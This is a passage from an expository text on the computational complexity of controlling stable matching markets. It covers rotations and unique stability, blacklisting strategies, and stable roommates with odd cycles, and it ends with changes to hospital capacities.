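| {m1w1, m2w2, m3w3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {m1w2, m2w1, m3w3} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {m1w2, m2w3, m3w1} | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| {m1w3, m2w1, m3w2} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {m1w3, m2w2, m3w1} | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The fourth and fifth matchings are both two swaps from stability, but the fourth has one blocking pair and the fifth has two. An organiser should count blocking pairs if the worry is how many couples might leave, and swaps if the aim is to persuade people.

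A matching can be a short distance from stability even when someone in it is very dissatisfied. In {m1w2, m2w1, m3w3}, m1 has his last choice and could get his first by leaving his partner for w1. The matching is still only one swap from stability, because w1 ranks m1 just above m2. The swap distance depends only on how easily the outsider could change the mind of either m1 or w1, and w1 is the easier one to change.

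In their preliminary experiments on random markets, Boehmer and colleagues also tried random target matchings. With Reorder, the outsider had to rewrite close to half of all the lists on average. They were surprised that choosing the agents carefully was so little better than rewriting every list on one side, which always works and takes exactly half.

A rough calculation suggests why. In a random market, a man prefers any given other woman to his assigned partner with probability one half, and she prefers him to hers with the same probability. On average, a quarter of the pairs outside the matching therefore block it. With 100 men and 100 women, that is 2,475 blocking pairs, or about 25 for each agent. To leave an agent's list unchanged, the outsider must rewrite the lists of everyone who forms a blocking pair with that agent. The outsider can therefore leave few lists unchanged, mainly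 those of the few agents who happen to have very good partners.

In practice, an outsider would probably not choose a target matching at random. Someone who starts from a stable matching and wants only a few people to swap partners may face far fewer blocking pairs, and the same algorithms would find the cheapest way to remove them.

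## Making a chosen matching the only stable one

An outsider who makes M\* stable may still not get it, because the market may have other stable matchings and the organiser may use one of those. Achieving Exact-Unique, the goal of making M\* the only stable matching, removes this risk. Many real matching schemes are designed to produce a stable outcome, and as Gonczarowski (2013) notes in *Manipulation of Stable Matchings using Minimal Blacklists*, any such scheme will produce M\* if it is the only stable matching.

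An organiser may have better reasons for wanting a chosen matching to be the only stable one. Professor X expected arguments about which stable matching to use, and having only one would avoid them. It would also mean that no agent could gain by lying while everyone else is truthful, by the theorem of Demange, Gale and Sotomayor.

An organiser can check whether a matching is the only stable one by running deferred acceptance twice, once with the men proposing and once with the women proposing, and seeing whether both runs produce it. Finding the fewest changes that make both runs produce a chosen matching is harder. Boehmer and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for forbidding pairs and prove the problem NP-hard for the other four actions.

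In the example market, suppose the outsider wants the men's best matching, {m1w1, m2w3, m3w2}. It is already stable, but so is {m1w1, m2w2, m3w3}.

### Rotations

A man's *rotation successor* is the first woman below his partner on his list who prefers him to her own partner. In the men's best matching, every man has one.

| Man | Partner | Women he ranks below her | Rotation successor |
|---|---|---|---|
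| m1 | w1 | w3, w2 | w2 |
| m2 | w3 | w1, w2 | w2 |
| m3 | w2 | w3 | w3 |

After w3, m2's next choice is w1, but she prefers m1 to him. His next choice, w2, would leave m3 for him. Then m3 would pair with w3, whom m2 has just left, and everyone would have a partner again.

This closed exchange is the *rotation* (m2, w3), (m3, w2). A rotation is a sequence of matched pairs in which each man's rotation successor is the woman in the next pair, and the last man's successor is the woman in the first pair. If m1 left w1 for his successor, w2, he would also start a chain of moves, but no man would take his place with w1, so he is not part of the rotation.

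If all the men in a rotation move to their successors, the new matching is also stable. A man in the rotation cannot block it with a woman he ranks between his old and new partners, because she prefers her partner to him. He also cannot block it with a woman he ranks above his old partner, because she turned him down before and the exchange leaves no woman with a worse partner. In the example, the exchange leads to the women's best matching.

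Conversely, if M\* is stable but is not the women's best stable matching, it contains a rotation. Each man whose partner differs between the two matchings does worse in the women's best, and his partner there prefers him to her partner in M\*. He therefore has a rotation successor, whom he likes at least as well as his partner in the women's best. The successor must also have different partners in the two matchings, since otherwise she and he would block the women's best. Her partner in M\* is therefore another man in this group. Moving repeatedly from each man to his successor's partner in M\* stays within the group, which is finite, so it eventually returns to a man already visited and completes a rotation.

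The same holds if men and women swap roles. A stable matching is therefore the only one exactly when it contains no rotation of this kind and no rotation in which the women move down their lists. The men's best matching never contains the second kind, so the outsider has only one rotation to remove.

Forbidding m2 and w2 from pairing removes it, because no other woman below w3 on m2's list would take him. One swap in w3's list, putting m2 above m3, also works. She then prefers m2 to m3, so m3 has no successor.

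But a swap that puts m2 above m1 in w1's list fails. It breaks up the old rotation, since m2's successor is now w1 instead of w2. However, w1 would leave m1 for m2, m1 would go to w2, and w2 would drop m3, who would go to w3. The three pairs form a new rotation, which leads to a second stable matching, {m1w2, m2w1, m3w3}. Of the twelve possible single swaps in this market, only the one at the top of w3's list makes the men's best matching the only stable one.

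### Which pairs to forbid

Forbidding one pair in every rotation can fail in the same way, because a man who loses his successor may get a new one and join a new rotation. The outsider therefore has to plan for all the successors at once. Boehmer and colleagues do this with two weighted networks, one for each side.

A woman is a *candidate* for a man if he ranks her below his partner in M\* and she prefers him to her own partner in M\*. His rotation successor is the first candidate on his list. The outsider has to forbid him from pairing with the first two candidates to make the third his successor, and with all of them to leave him without one.

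1. Forbid every pair that blocks M\*, since no solution can do without this.
2. Draw a point for each man and one more, called the sink. From each man, draw an arc to the partner of each of his candidates. Its weight is the number of candidates he ranks above her. Draw another arc from him to the sink, with the number of all his candidates as its weight.
3. Choose one arc out of each man's point so that the chosen arcs form no cycle and their total weight is as small as possible. Every man's route then ends at the sink.
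4. Do the same for the women, with the roles exchanged.
5. Forbid the pairs that the weights of the chosen arcs stand for.

In the example, no pair blocks the target and the men's network has six arcs.

| Arc | Pair to forbid | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| m1 → m3 | none | 0 |
| m1 → sink | m1w2 | 1 |
| m2 → m3 | none | 0 |
| m2 → sink | m2w2 | 1 |
| m3 → m2 | none | 0 |
| m3 → sink | m3w3 | 1 |

The three arcs of weight 0 cannot all be chosen, because m2 and m3 would form a cycle. One of those two has to go to the sink instead, by an arc of weight 1, and the outsider forbids either m2w2 or m3w3. Sending m1 to the sink would also add weight 1 but leave the cycle in place. In the women's network, w1 leads to w2 with weight 0, and w2 and w3 have no candidates, so they lead to the sink with weight 0, which makes the total weight for both networks 1.

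A choice of arcs like that in step 3 is called a *spanning anti-arborescence*. In 1967, Jack Edmonds published a fast method for finding the one with the lowest total weight. The method first picks the lowest-weight arc leaving each point. If some of these arcs form a cycle, it merges the cycle into a single point and reduces the weight of each arc leaving the cycle by the weight of the arc it would replace. It then repeats these steps on the smaller network. For m2 and m3, both arcs leaving the cycle have a new weight of 1, so the method can choose either.

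The outsider can treat the two networks separately because no forbidden pair counts in both. In a pair that counts in the men's network, the woman prefers the man to her partner but he prefers his own partner to her, while in the women's network only the man prefers the other to his partner. If both preferred each other to their partners, they would already be a blocking pair, which step 1 has dealt with. The whole method takes O(n²) time.

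The outsider does not always have to forbid every pair between a man and his candidates. Suppose the target is {m1w2, m2w3, m3w1}. The outsider first forbids the blocking pair m1w1. Then m2 has two candidates, w1 and w2, and his first successor, w1, puts him in a rotation with m3. Forbidding m2w1 makes w2 his successor. Her partner, m1, is matched to his last choice and has no candidates, so this route ends at the sink and the outsider does not need to forbid m2w2.

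For the six complete matchings in the example market, the method gives the following numbers of pairs to forbid.

| Matching | To make it stable | To make it the only stable one |
|---|---|---|
| {m1w1, m2w3, m3w2} | 0 | 1 |
| {m1w1, m2w2, m3w3} | 0 | 1 |
| {m1w2, m2w1, m3w3} | 1 | 2 |
| {m1w2, m2w3, m3w1} | 1 | 2 |
| {m1w3, m2w1, m3w2} | 2 | 3 |
| {m1w3, m2w2, m3w1} | 3 | 3 |

The last matching needs no extra action, because removing its three blocking pairs leaves w2 as m2's only possible partner and m3 as w1's.

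Boehmer and colleagues suggest that an organiser could use the second number, the *distance from unique stability*, to choose between several stable matchings. This does not help in this market because the two stable matchings have the same distance. They also tie if the organiser counts swaps, because one swap in w3's list makes the first matching the only stable one, and one swap in m3's list, which puts w3 above w2, does the same for the second.

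### Why rewriting lists is harder

Forbidding a pair can change the rotation successor of only one of its two members. But if the outsider rewrites a woman's list, she may become the rotation successor of many men at once, or cease to be the successor of many. Boehmer and colleagues use this to translate Hitting Set, the problem of finding k elements that include at least one from every given set, into Exact-Unique with the Reorder action.

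Each element becomes an element man and an element woman. Each set becomes two men and two women, called man A, man B, woman A and woman B here.

| Agent | Preferences, best first |
|---|---|
| Element man | his element woman |
| Element woman | her element man |
| Man A | woman A, the element women of the set's elements, woman B |
| Man B | woman B, woman A |
| Woman A | man B, man A |
| Woman B | man A, man B |

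Everyone ranks the remaining agents below these. The target matching pairs each element man with his element woman, each man A with his woman A and each man B with his woman B. Every man has his first choice, so this matching is stable. But in each set the two men can trade partners, which gives both women their first choice. Each element woman already has her first choice, so she would not take man A and cannot prevent the trade.

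Suppose the outsider rewrites an element woman's list so that she ranks every man A above her element man. Nothing changes as long as the men keep their first choices. But if a man A whose set contains her element lost woman A, he would now go to the element woman before woman B. She would accept him and leave her element man. No woman prefers that element man to the partner she has, so he has no successor. The chain of moves therefore ends with him, and the set no longer has a rotation.

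For example, take the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. The market has ten men and ten women, and it has eight stable matchings because each set can trade partners or not. If the outsider rewrites the list of element woman 2, the first two sets can no longer trade, and two stable matchings remain. Rewriting the list of element woman 3 as well leaves only the target. One Reorder is not enough, because no element is in all three sets.

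The outsider secures a matching by making some women rank their intended partners lower, because lowering one element man deals with every set that contains his element. The more obvious plan is to raise an intended partner, for instance by moving man A to the top of woman A's list. She would then refuse man B and the trade would be impossible, but each such action deals with only one set.

In general, if at most k Reorders are enough, the network of sets has a solution with at most k elements. We build it by taking one element for each agent whose list changed. For an element agent, we take that agent's element, and for an agent in a set, we take any element of the set. If these elements missed some set, the lists of its four agents and all its element women would be unchanged, so the trade in that set would still lead to a second stable matching.

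The problem is NP-hard, and W[2]-hard when parameterized by the budget k, even if the target is already stable and the outsider may change only the women's lists. The difficulty therefore lies in eliminating the other stable matchings, since removing blocking pairs is easy for Reorder.

Professor X might not care which stable matching remains as long as there is only one. Boehmer and colleagues remark that their proofs also show this goal to be just as hard.

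### Rewriting only a few lists

An exhaustive search may be feasible when the budget is small, as it was when Professor X asked only two people to change their rankings. There are too many possible rankings to try, so Boehmer and colleagues search through rotation successors instead.

Rewriting an agent's list affects only whose successor the agent can be and who the agent's own successor is. Whose successor the agent can be depends on the people ranked above the intended partner, because the agent would leave that partner for them. The agent's own successor depends on the people ranked below the partner, and the outsider can place the chosen successor directly after the partner.

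The method therefore tries every choice of ℓ agents and, for each of them, every possible successor, including none. It discards choices that contradict one another or leave a blocking pair in which neither agent's list changes. Each remaining man then has a limited number of possible successors. His successor can be the first woman below his partner who would take him and whose list stays the same. It can also be any woman with a rewritten list whom he ranks between his partner and that first woman, because the outsider can decide whether a woman with a rewritten list prefers him to her partner.

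The method represents these possibilities as arcs, as it does for forbidden pairs. The arcs have no weights here because the Reorders are already counted. The method looks for a choice of arcs without a cycle, then does the same for the women. If it finds such a choice for each side, it can write the new lists.

This takes O(2^ℓ n^(2ℓ+2)) steps. With 20 projects, 20 students and two lists to rewrite, that is roughly 256 million steps, which a computer can easily handle. If Professor X has already decided that the two newest group members should change their lists, the method can skip choosing the agents and needs only about 160,000 steps. With five lists to rewrite and the agents still to be chosen, it needs more than 10^17. Since the problem is W[2]-hard, probably no method can avoid this kind of growth in running time.

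### Adding, deleting and swapping

With Add, the outsider can use newcomers in the same way as rewritten lists. In the proof for Add, the element women start in the reserve and already rank every man A above their element men. An absent element woman can't prevent a trade. Once she joins, she pairs with her element man but would leave him for any man A, so the sets that contain her element no longer have rotations.

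Finding the smallest sufficient set of newcomers is again Hitting Set, and it is W[2]-hard even if the outsider may add only women. The difficulty here comes only from the budget, because adding all the element women always works in these markets. For a single target pair, there may be no set of additions that works.

Deleting agents can also make a chosen matching the only stable one. In the example market, deleting m2 or m3 does this for what remains of the men's best matching. Deleting w2 or w3 fails, because the man who loses his partner then competes for the other woman. In general, the problem is NP-complete, by the same translation from Independent Set as for Exact-Exists. Boehmer and colleagues give a fast search for small numbers of deletions, but only for Exact-Exists. That search picks a blocking pair at each step, so it cannot choose further deletions once only rotations remain.

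The reduction for Swap adapts the Hitting Set market so that the outsider can rewrite k women's lists but not k+1. If the market has n agents on each side, n² dummy men are inserted directly below each element man in his element woman's list. Lowering him past the dummies takes n² swaps, and n more are enough to move him below everyone who matters. Longer rows of dummies put all other useful changes over the budget, which is k(n² + n) swaps. Changing k+1 lists takes at least (k+1)n² swaps, which exceeds the budget when n is greater than k.

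This proves that the problem is NP-complete, but the budget in the proof grows with the size of the market, so a fast method might still exist when the number of swaps is small. Boehmer and colleagues posed this question in 2021, and it still appears to be open. Chen and Schlotter's later work does not consider swaps. Gupta and Jain prove hardness for actions with arbitrary prices, which does not settle the case where every swap costs the same.

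### When all the women act together

Reorder is hard because only a limited number of lists can be changed. Gonczarowski studies women who act together and have no such limit. They know the men's lists and can also *blacklist* men (declare them unacceptable). Blacklisting a man has the same effect as forbidding the pair.

The women can force any complete matching in which every man finds his partner acceptable. In the simplest method, each woman blacklists everyone except her intended partner. With n agents on each side, this takes n(n−1) blacklist entries, or 9,900 for a hundred men and a hundred women, and the manipulation is obvious to anyone who sees the lists. In 1985, Gale and Sotomayor described a similar strategy for getting the women's best matching, in which each woman ends her list with the partner she would have in that matching. It remained an open question whether the women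 could use fewer blacklist entries if they also reordered their lists.

In the example market, suppose the women want their best matching, {m1w1, m2w2, m3w3}. One blacklist entry is enough to make it the only stable matching. If w3 blacklists m2, she sets off the same chain of refusals that got her m3 when she shortened her list on her own, and m2 ends up with w2. Cutting off every woman's list after her intended partner would take six entries, two per woman, because each woman already ranks her intended partner first.

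Reordering alone can't achieve this. When the men propose, w1 receives proposals from m1 and m3, and she has to keep m1 because he won't propose to her again. m3 then proposes to w2. Each woman now has exactly one proposal, so the procedure stops before w3 has a reason to refuse m2. A briber who can also influence the men does not need the blacklist, since one swap in m3's list is enough.

Gonczarowski generalises this chain of refusals. Every woman puts her intended partner first, which makes the target the women's best stable matching. To be the only stable matching, it must also be the men's best. If a woman has the wrong man when the proposals stop, she blacklists him, and the other women order their lists so that he is refused until he proposes to his intended partner. His intended partner accepts him and drops the man she was holding, who goes through the same process. The chain ends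 when the first woman's intended partner proposes to her.

Every man she has blacklisted is then with his intended partner, and so is her own partner, whom nobody has blacklisted. The chain has therefore matched more men as intended than it has used blacklist entries. This might not hold for a second chain, because the woman who starts it may already have refused several men and would have to blacklist them all. The method avoids this by merging chains where it can, so that a single refusal starts both.

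At most half of the women need blacklists. If b of the n women have them, the lists contain at most n − b names in total, which is less than one name per woman when averaged over all n women. No man is on more than one list. With a hundred agents on each side, the women need at most 99 entries in total, and they can find suitable lists in O(n³) steps.

These bounds are the best possible, because for some men's lists and some targets the women cannot use fewer or shorter blacklists. In the most uneven case, one woman has to blacklist 99 of the hundred men while the others blacklist nobody, so her list would still look suspicious. In other markets the women need no blacklists. Kobayashi and Matsui gave an exact condition for this in 2009 and a polynomial-time method for finding the women's lists.

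One extra man can also make blacklists unnecessary. Suppose m4 joins the example market and ranks w3 first. Then w3 can put him second on her list, after m3, and refuse m2 without blacklisting anyone. As before, m2 ends up with w2 and m3 with w3, who then drops m4. The other women refuse m4 too, and he stays single. Gonczarowski proves that when men outnumber women, the women can force, without blacklists, any matching that gives all of them acceptable partners, provided the men who are to stay single find all the women acceptable.

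If there are more women than men, some women must stay single. Each of them may need to blacklist every man, because a man who prefers her to his intended partner would otherwise form a blocking pair with her.

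## Creating a stable matching where none exists

A two-sided market always has a stable matching, so an outsider only has to influence which one it has. In the *Stable Roommates* problem, the agents form a single group and any two may be paired, as when students share double rooms or friends pair up for tennis. Such a market may have no stable matching, and an outsider may want to change it just so that one exists.

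Gale and Shapley showed with four people that a stable matching may not exist.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 |
| r2 | r3 | r1 | r4 |
| r3 | r1 | r2 | r4 |
| r4 | r1 | r2 | r3 |

One of the first three has to share with r4. If r1 does, r2 and r3 share, but r3 prefers r1 to r2, and r1 prefers anyone to r4. The same problem arises if r2 or r3 shares with r4.

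Donald Knuth conjectured that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a market has a stable matching. Robert Irving disproved this in 1985, assuming P ≠ NP, with a polynomial-time method that finds a stable matching or shows that there is none. Large random markets usually have no stable matching. Chin and Michelen (2026) proved in *The random stable roommates problem typically has no solution* that if the number of agents n is even and all preference lists are equally likely, a stable matching exists with probability at most n^(−1/17) for large enough n. In earlier simulations by Boris Pittel and Irving, the share of markets with a stable matching fell from about 64% with 100 agents to 33% with 2,000.

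### Stable partitions

In 1991, Jimmy Tan identified the obstacle. He proved that the agents in any such market form a *stable partition*, an arrangement in cycles where each agent has a predecessor and a successor. It meets two conditions:

1. In a cycle of three or more, every agent prefers its successor to its predecessor.
2. No two agents prefer each other to their predecessors.

A cycle of two is an ordinary pair, in which each partner is both the predecessor and the successor of the other. An agent can also be alone in the partition, in which case the second condition treats it as preferring any acceptable partner to its "predecessor". In the example, r1, r2 and r3 form a cycle in that order, and r4 is alone.

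A stable partition describes a stable way to share time, in which every agent spends half its time with its predecessor and half with its successor. For example, r1, r2 and r3 each split their time between the other two. Sharing time may be acceptable in a sports schedule, but not for students who need a room.

An even cycle of length four or more splits into pairs, but an odd cycle leaves one agent unmatched. Tan proved that a stable matching exists exactly when a stable partition has no odd cycle of length three or more. All stable partitions of a market have the same odd cycles, and Tan's method finds a stable partition in O(n²) steps.

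### Removing one agent from each odd cycle

An outsider can create a stable matching by removing any one agent from each odd cycle of three or more agents, then pairing neighbours among the agents left in the cycles. In the example, if r1 is removed, r2 shares with r3 and r4 stays alone.

The resulting matching is stable because every remaining agent has a partner at least as good as its predecessor, except those who were already alone. If two agents formed a blocking pair, each would prefer the other to its predecessor, which the second condition rules out.

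It is less obvious that no smaller set of removals works, because the outsider can sometimes repair an odd cycle by removing somebody outside it, and one such removal might seem able to repair several cycles at once. Suppose r5 joins the example market, r4 and r5 rank each other first, r4 ranks r3 second, and r3 moves r4 to the top of its list. The odd cycle r1, r2, r3 remains. If the outsider removes r5, r4 can share with r3, and r1 can share with r2.

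Tan proved that this cannot happen. In *Manipulating the outcome of stable matching and roommates problems*, Bérczi, Csáji and Király give a simpler proof by comparing a stable partition of the original market with a stable matching after some set of removals. An agent is a *winner* if it prefers its new partner to its predecessor and this partner is not its successor. The partner of a winner is a *loser*. By the second condition, a loser prefers its predecessor, and therefore also its successor, to its new partner. No agent is both a winner and a loser, so there are equally many of each. An agent that was alone in the partition is never a loser, because it and its winning partner would have violated the second condition.

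If the predecessor of a loser is still in the market and is not a winner, its partner is at best its own predecessor, so it would form a blocking pair with the loser. The predecessor of every loser must therefore be either a winner or removed. So each cycle has at least as many winners and removed agents combined as losers.

In an odd cycle, they outnumber the losers by at least one. Setting aside every loser together with its predecessor leaves an odd number of agents, so at least one unbroken stretch of the cycle contains an odd number of them. If nobody in this stretch were a winner or gone, its members could pair up with neighbours in the stretch, but since their number is odd, at least one would be single or have a partner worse than its predecessor. That agent and its predecessor would then form a blocking pair, which is impossible in a stable matching.

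Across all cycles, the number of winners plus the number of removed agents is at least the number of losers plus the number of odd cycles of three or more agents. There are as many winners as losers, so the outsider must remove at least as many agents as there are such odd cycles. In the example with r5, the winner, r3, is in the odd cycle. The loser, r4, is in a pair with r5, whose removal makes up for that loser.

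The number of removals is usually small. In *Perspectives on Unsolvability in the Roommates Problem*, Glitzner and Manlove (2025) generated 7,000 random markets for each size and type of preference. When all lists were equally likely, markets with 500 agents and no stable matching had 2.15 odd cycles on average, with ten or eleven agents in each, so removing about two agents was enough. The average was 12.58 cycles when agents mostly preferred people close to them on a map, with some random variation. In the worst case, all the agents are in cycles of three, and the outsider has to remove a third of them.

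### Agents with several partners

The method requires a free choice of agent from each cycle, so it fails if some agents are protected. Bérczi, Csáji and Király prove that the problem is NP-hard in that case, even with no limit on the number of removals.

They also prove that the problem is NP-complete if some agents can have up to three partners. Their proof starts from two-sided markets in which some women accept exactly two men and like them equally. If a pair blocks only when both strictly improve, it is NP-hard to decide whether such a market has a stable matching that gives everyone a partner.

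In the new market, each of these women becomes two agents, one for each man she accepts. Both copies belong to a gadget of eight agents that has no stable matching on its own. The only way to repair the gadget by removing one agent is to remove one of the two copies, and the budget allows one removal per gadget. The outsider therefore has to choose which man each woman can still be matched with. Each man also belongs to a potential odd cycle with two extra agents, so the market has a stable matching only if every man finds a partner outside his cycle.

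The difficulty comes from removing whole agents. If the outsider can take away one place at a time, the problem stays easy, because one can split an agent that has three places into three copies with one place each.

### Adding agents

If the outsider can only add agents, creating a stable matching is NP-complete. Chen and Schlotter prove this by translating Independent Set into this problem. Independent Set is the search for k points in a network, no two of which are linked. The market starts with k groups of three agents, each forming an odd cycle. The reserve contains one agent for each point of the network, and the budget is k.

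| Agent | Preferences, best first |
|---|---|
| Agent for a point | the agents for linked points, s1, s2, ..., sk |
| si | the agents for the points, ai, bi |
| ai | bi, si |
| bi | si, ai |

To repair a group, the outsider has to find its s-agent a partner from the reserve, which leaves the other two to pair up. If two of these partners represent linked points, they prefer each other to their s-agents and form a blocking pair, so the k partners must represent points with no links between them. Conversely, if the network has k such points, adding their agents creates a stable matching. Everyone has a partner in this matching, so the same proof also covers the goal of giving everyone a partner.

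In the earlier four-point network with links AB, AC, BC and CD, if there are two groups, the outsider can create a stable matching by adding the agents for A and D. Adding those for A and B fails, because they pair up with each other and both groups keep their odd cycles. With three groups, even adding all four agents would fail, because any three of the points include a linked pair.

The argument doesn't depend on the limit on additions, so the problem is hard even with an unlimited budget. A small budget doesn't make it easy either, because Independent Set is W[1]-hard when parameterized by k, and here k is also the budget.

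### Forbidding pairs and almost stable matchings

An outsider who has to keep everyone in the market can forbid pairs instead. Forbidding each blocking pair takes one action, so the outsider needs an *almost stable* matching, one with as few blocking pairs as possible. In the four-agent market, {r1r4, r2r3} has only one blocking pair, r1r3, so forbidding that pair makes the matching stable.

Forbidding pairs can lead to a different matching than deleting agents. Suppose r5 joins the original four agents and everybody ranks r5 last. Removing r1 makes {r2r3, r4r5} stable. But if r1 stays in the market without a partner, both r3 and r4 would leave their partners for r1, so the outsider would have to forbid two pairs. The matching {r1r4, r2r3}, with r5 alone, still has only one blocking pair.

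Removing r2 or r3 instead leads to the same difference. *A new solution for the roommate problem* (Biró, Inarra and Molis, 2014) found that almost stable matchings are in general incompatible with *maximum stable matchings*, which have as many pairs as possible without any blocking pair among the matched agents. Maximum stable matchings are the ones that come from removing as few agents as possible.

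Forbidding pairs is also much harder to plan. Removing an agent eliminates every blocking pair that includes it, but an outsider who forbids pairs has to deal with each one separately. David Abraham, Péter Biró and David Manlove proved in 2006 that finding a matching with the fewest blocking pairs is NP-hard, even if everyone accepts everyone. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a factor of n^(1/2−ε) of the minimum, for any ε above zero. They also gave an exhaustive method that takes about n^(2β+2) steps if β blocking pairs are allowed. With 100 agents, this is about 100 million steps for one blocking pair and 10^16 for three.

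Chen, Hermelin and colleagues (2017) proved in *How hard is it to satisfy (almost) all roommates?* that minimizing the number of blocking pairs is W[1]-hard when parameterized by that number, even if nobody lists more than five people. Short lists do make approximation easier. If nobody lists more than d people, a method by Biró and colleagues finds a matching with at most 2d − 3 times the minimum number of blocking pairs, or seven times for lists of five.

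An organiser may also care about how the blocking pairs are spread, because somebody who belongs to ten of them has ten chances to find a better partner and may reasonably feel badly treated. Glitzner and Manlove (2026), in *A Minimax Perspective on Almost-Stable Matchings*, therefore try to minimise the largest number of blocking pairs that any one agent belongs to. They prove that deciding whether a matching exists in which nobody belongs to more than one blocking pair is NP-complete, even if all preference lists are short. The problem is easy if nobody lists more than two people. In their experiments, matchings that spread the blocking pairs well were very likely to exist, so the main difficulty is finding them.

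### Other goals in a one-sided market

The goals from two-sided markets also make sense here. Chen and Schlotter settled most of the remaining open cases for adding agents, deleting agents and forbidding pairs.

| Goal in Stable Roommates | Add | Delete | Forbid pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stable matching exists | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| A stable matching gives everyone a partner | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
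| A chosen agent is matched | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| A chosen pair is in a stable matching | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| A chosen matching is stable | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial |
| A chosen matching is the only stable one | NP-hard | NP-hard | open |

Chen and colleagues list the last entry as an open challenge in their survey of control problems. The method for two-sided markets uses a separate network for each side, but the agents in a one-sided market aren't divided into sides.

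For a chosen pair, Chen and Schlotter extend the two-sided deletion algorithm. Their version keeps the first two steps, listing the rivals and striking out pairings, but then computes a stable partition of what remains instead of running deferred acceptance. The outsider deletes every rival who is alone in the partition and one agent from each odd cycle of three or more agents.

In the four-agent market, one deletion is enough to create some stable matching, but matching r1 with r4 takes two. Agent r1 prefers both r2 and r3 to r4, so either would break the match if it also preferred r1 to its own partner. Since r3 ranks r1 first, it would leave any other partner for r1 and must be deleted. The only partner r2 would not leave for r1 is r3, so r2 must be deleted too.

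The proof that fewer deletions are never enough uses a 1995 result by Tan and Yuang-Cheh Hsueh, who showed that removing one agent eliminates at most one of the original odd cycles, counting an agent alone as a cycle of one. In a two-sided market, men and women alternate along every longer cycle, so its length is even. This leaves only the single rivals to delete, as in the original algorithm.

In the last five rows, the only known difference from two-sided markets is in adding agents to make a chosen matching stable. Every addition was forced in the two-sided case, but in Chen and Schlotter's one-sided market the outsider can choose which agents to add. They again start from Independent Set and give each point of the network three agents, a, b and c, whose intended partners a′, b′ and c′ are all in the reserve.

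| Agent | Preferences, best first |
|---|---|
| a | a′, b, c |
| b | b′, a |
| c | c′, a |
| a′ | the a′ agents of linked points, a |
| b′ | b |
| c′ | c |

Without any additions, a forms blocking pairs with b and c. The outsider can add either a′ alone or both b′ and c′. But the outsider cannot choose the first option at two linked points, because their a′ agents would leave their partners for each other. In a network of p points, 2p − k additions are therefore enough exactly when some k points have no links between them. For the four-point network above, six additions are enough, for example with a′ alone added at A and D, but five are not.

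This proof requires incomplete preference lists. If every agent accepted every other agent, any two agents without their intended partners would form a blocking pair, so at most one agent could stay single. The outsider could try each agent as the single one, and all the useful additions would then be forced, as in a two-sided market.

Finding the smallest total change in ratings that makes a chosen matching stable is also harder in a one-sided market. Bérczi, Csáji and Király translate Vertex Cover on an arbitrary network into this problem. Each node becomes an agent that rates its intended partner one point below the agents for linked nodes. Two linked agents therefore prefer each other to their partners, and at least one of them must raise its partner's rating by one. The agents that do this form a vertex cover. The fast methods for two-sided networks no longer apply, but another polynomial-time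 method always finds a solution whose total change is at most twice the minimum. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller factor.

### Ties

If agents may rank several people equally, an outsider may find it hard even to tell whether a one-sided market needs changing. Chen, Hermelin and colleagues note that deciding whether such a market has a stable matching is NP-complete, even if a pair blocks only when both agents strictly improve.

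A two-sided market with ties always has a stable matching in this sense, but it may not have one under a stricter definition. A matching is *super-stable* if no two agents who are not matched to each other find each other at least as good as their current partners. Suppose one doctor likes two hospitals equally, and each hospital has one place and wants the doctor. Whichever hospital the doctor joins, the other still wants the doctor, who would be just as happy there, so no super-stable matching exists. Removing either hospital creates a super-stable matching, in which the doctor joins the remaining one.

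*Modifying an Instance of the Super-Stable Matching Problem* (Kamiyama, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the fewest hospitals to remove. Each doctor proposes to all the hospitals tied at the top of their remaining list. A hospital keeps a proposal only if it strictly prefers that doctor to every other doctor who has proposed, including those it has already rejected. The doctors then move down their lists until there are no new rejections.

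Some matching gives every doctor with remaining proposals one of the hospitals those proposals went to. The outsider removes each hospital that received a proposal but is empty in this matching. In the example, both hospitals keep the doctor's proposal, so the outsider removes the one the doctor does not join.

Kamiyama proves that no smaller set of hospitals is enough. But if the outsider may remove both doctors and hospitals, with a separate limit for each side, the problem is NP-complete.

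## Changing the number of places

Authorities often change how many people a hospital, school or college may take, but they seldom remove a whole hospital from a market. Gokhale, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Capacity Modification in the Stable Matching Problem*, mention that nineteen Delhi University colleges together added 2,000 places in 2016. A new place can affect people at other institutions too, because whoever takes it may leave another place free.

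In such a market, each hospital has a *capacity*, the largest number of doctors it can take, and each doctor has at most one job. A doctor and a hospital form a blocking pair if the doctor prefers the hospital to their current position and the hospital either has a free place or prefers the doctor to one of the doctors it has taken.

We can turn this market into a one-to-one market by replacing each hospital that has c places with c copies of it. The copies are the men, and each has the hospital's preference list. The doctors are the women, and they all rank a hospital's copies consecutively and in the same order. The stable matchings of the two markets correspond exactly, and adding a place to a hospital means adding one more copy.

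Suppose two doctors, d1 and d2, both prefer hospital h1 to hospital h2, and both hospitals prefer d1. If h1 has no places and h2 has one, d1 works at h2 and d2 has no job. If h1 then gets one place, d1 moves there and d2 takes the job at h2, so one new place makes both doctors better off.

### Who gains and who loses

Gokhale and colleagues study what happens when one hospital gets an extra place. No doctor does worse, whether the doctors or the hospitals propose, because adding agents on one side never hurts the other side. But the hospital may do worse, as Tayfun Sönmez showed in 1997 with two hospitals and three doctors.

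| Agent | Preferences, best first |
|---|---|
| d1 | h2, h1 |
| d2 and d3 | h1, h2 |
| h1 | d1, d2, d3 |
| h2 | d3, d2, d1 |

Both hospitals care most about their best doctor, so h1 would rather have d1 alone than d2 and d3 together.

| Places at h1 and h2 | Result if doctors propose | Result if hospitals propose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | h1: d1; h2: d3 | h1: d1; h2: d3 |
| 2 and 1 | h1: d2, d3; h2: d1 | h1: d1, d2; h2: d3 |
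| 2 and 2 | h1: d2, d3; h2: d1 | h1: d2, d3; h2: d1 |

When the doctors propose and each hospital has one place, d2 and d3 both apply to h1. h1 rejects d3, who then displaces d1 at h2, and d1 goes to h1. If h1 has two places, it keeps both d2 and d3, so d1 stays at h2 and h1 does not get d1, its favourite.

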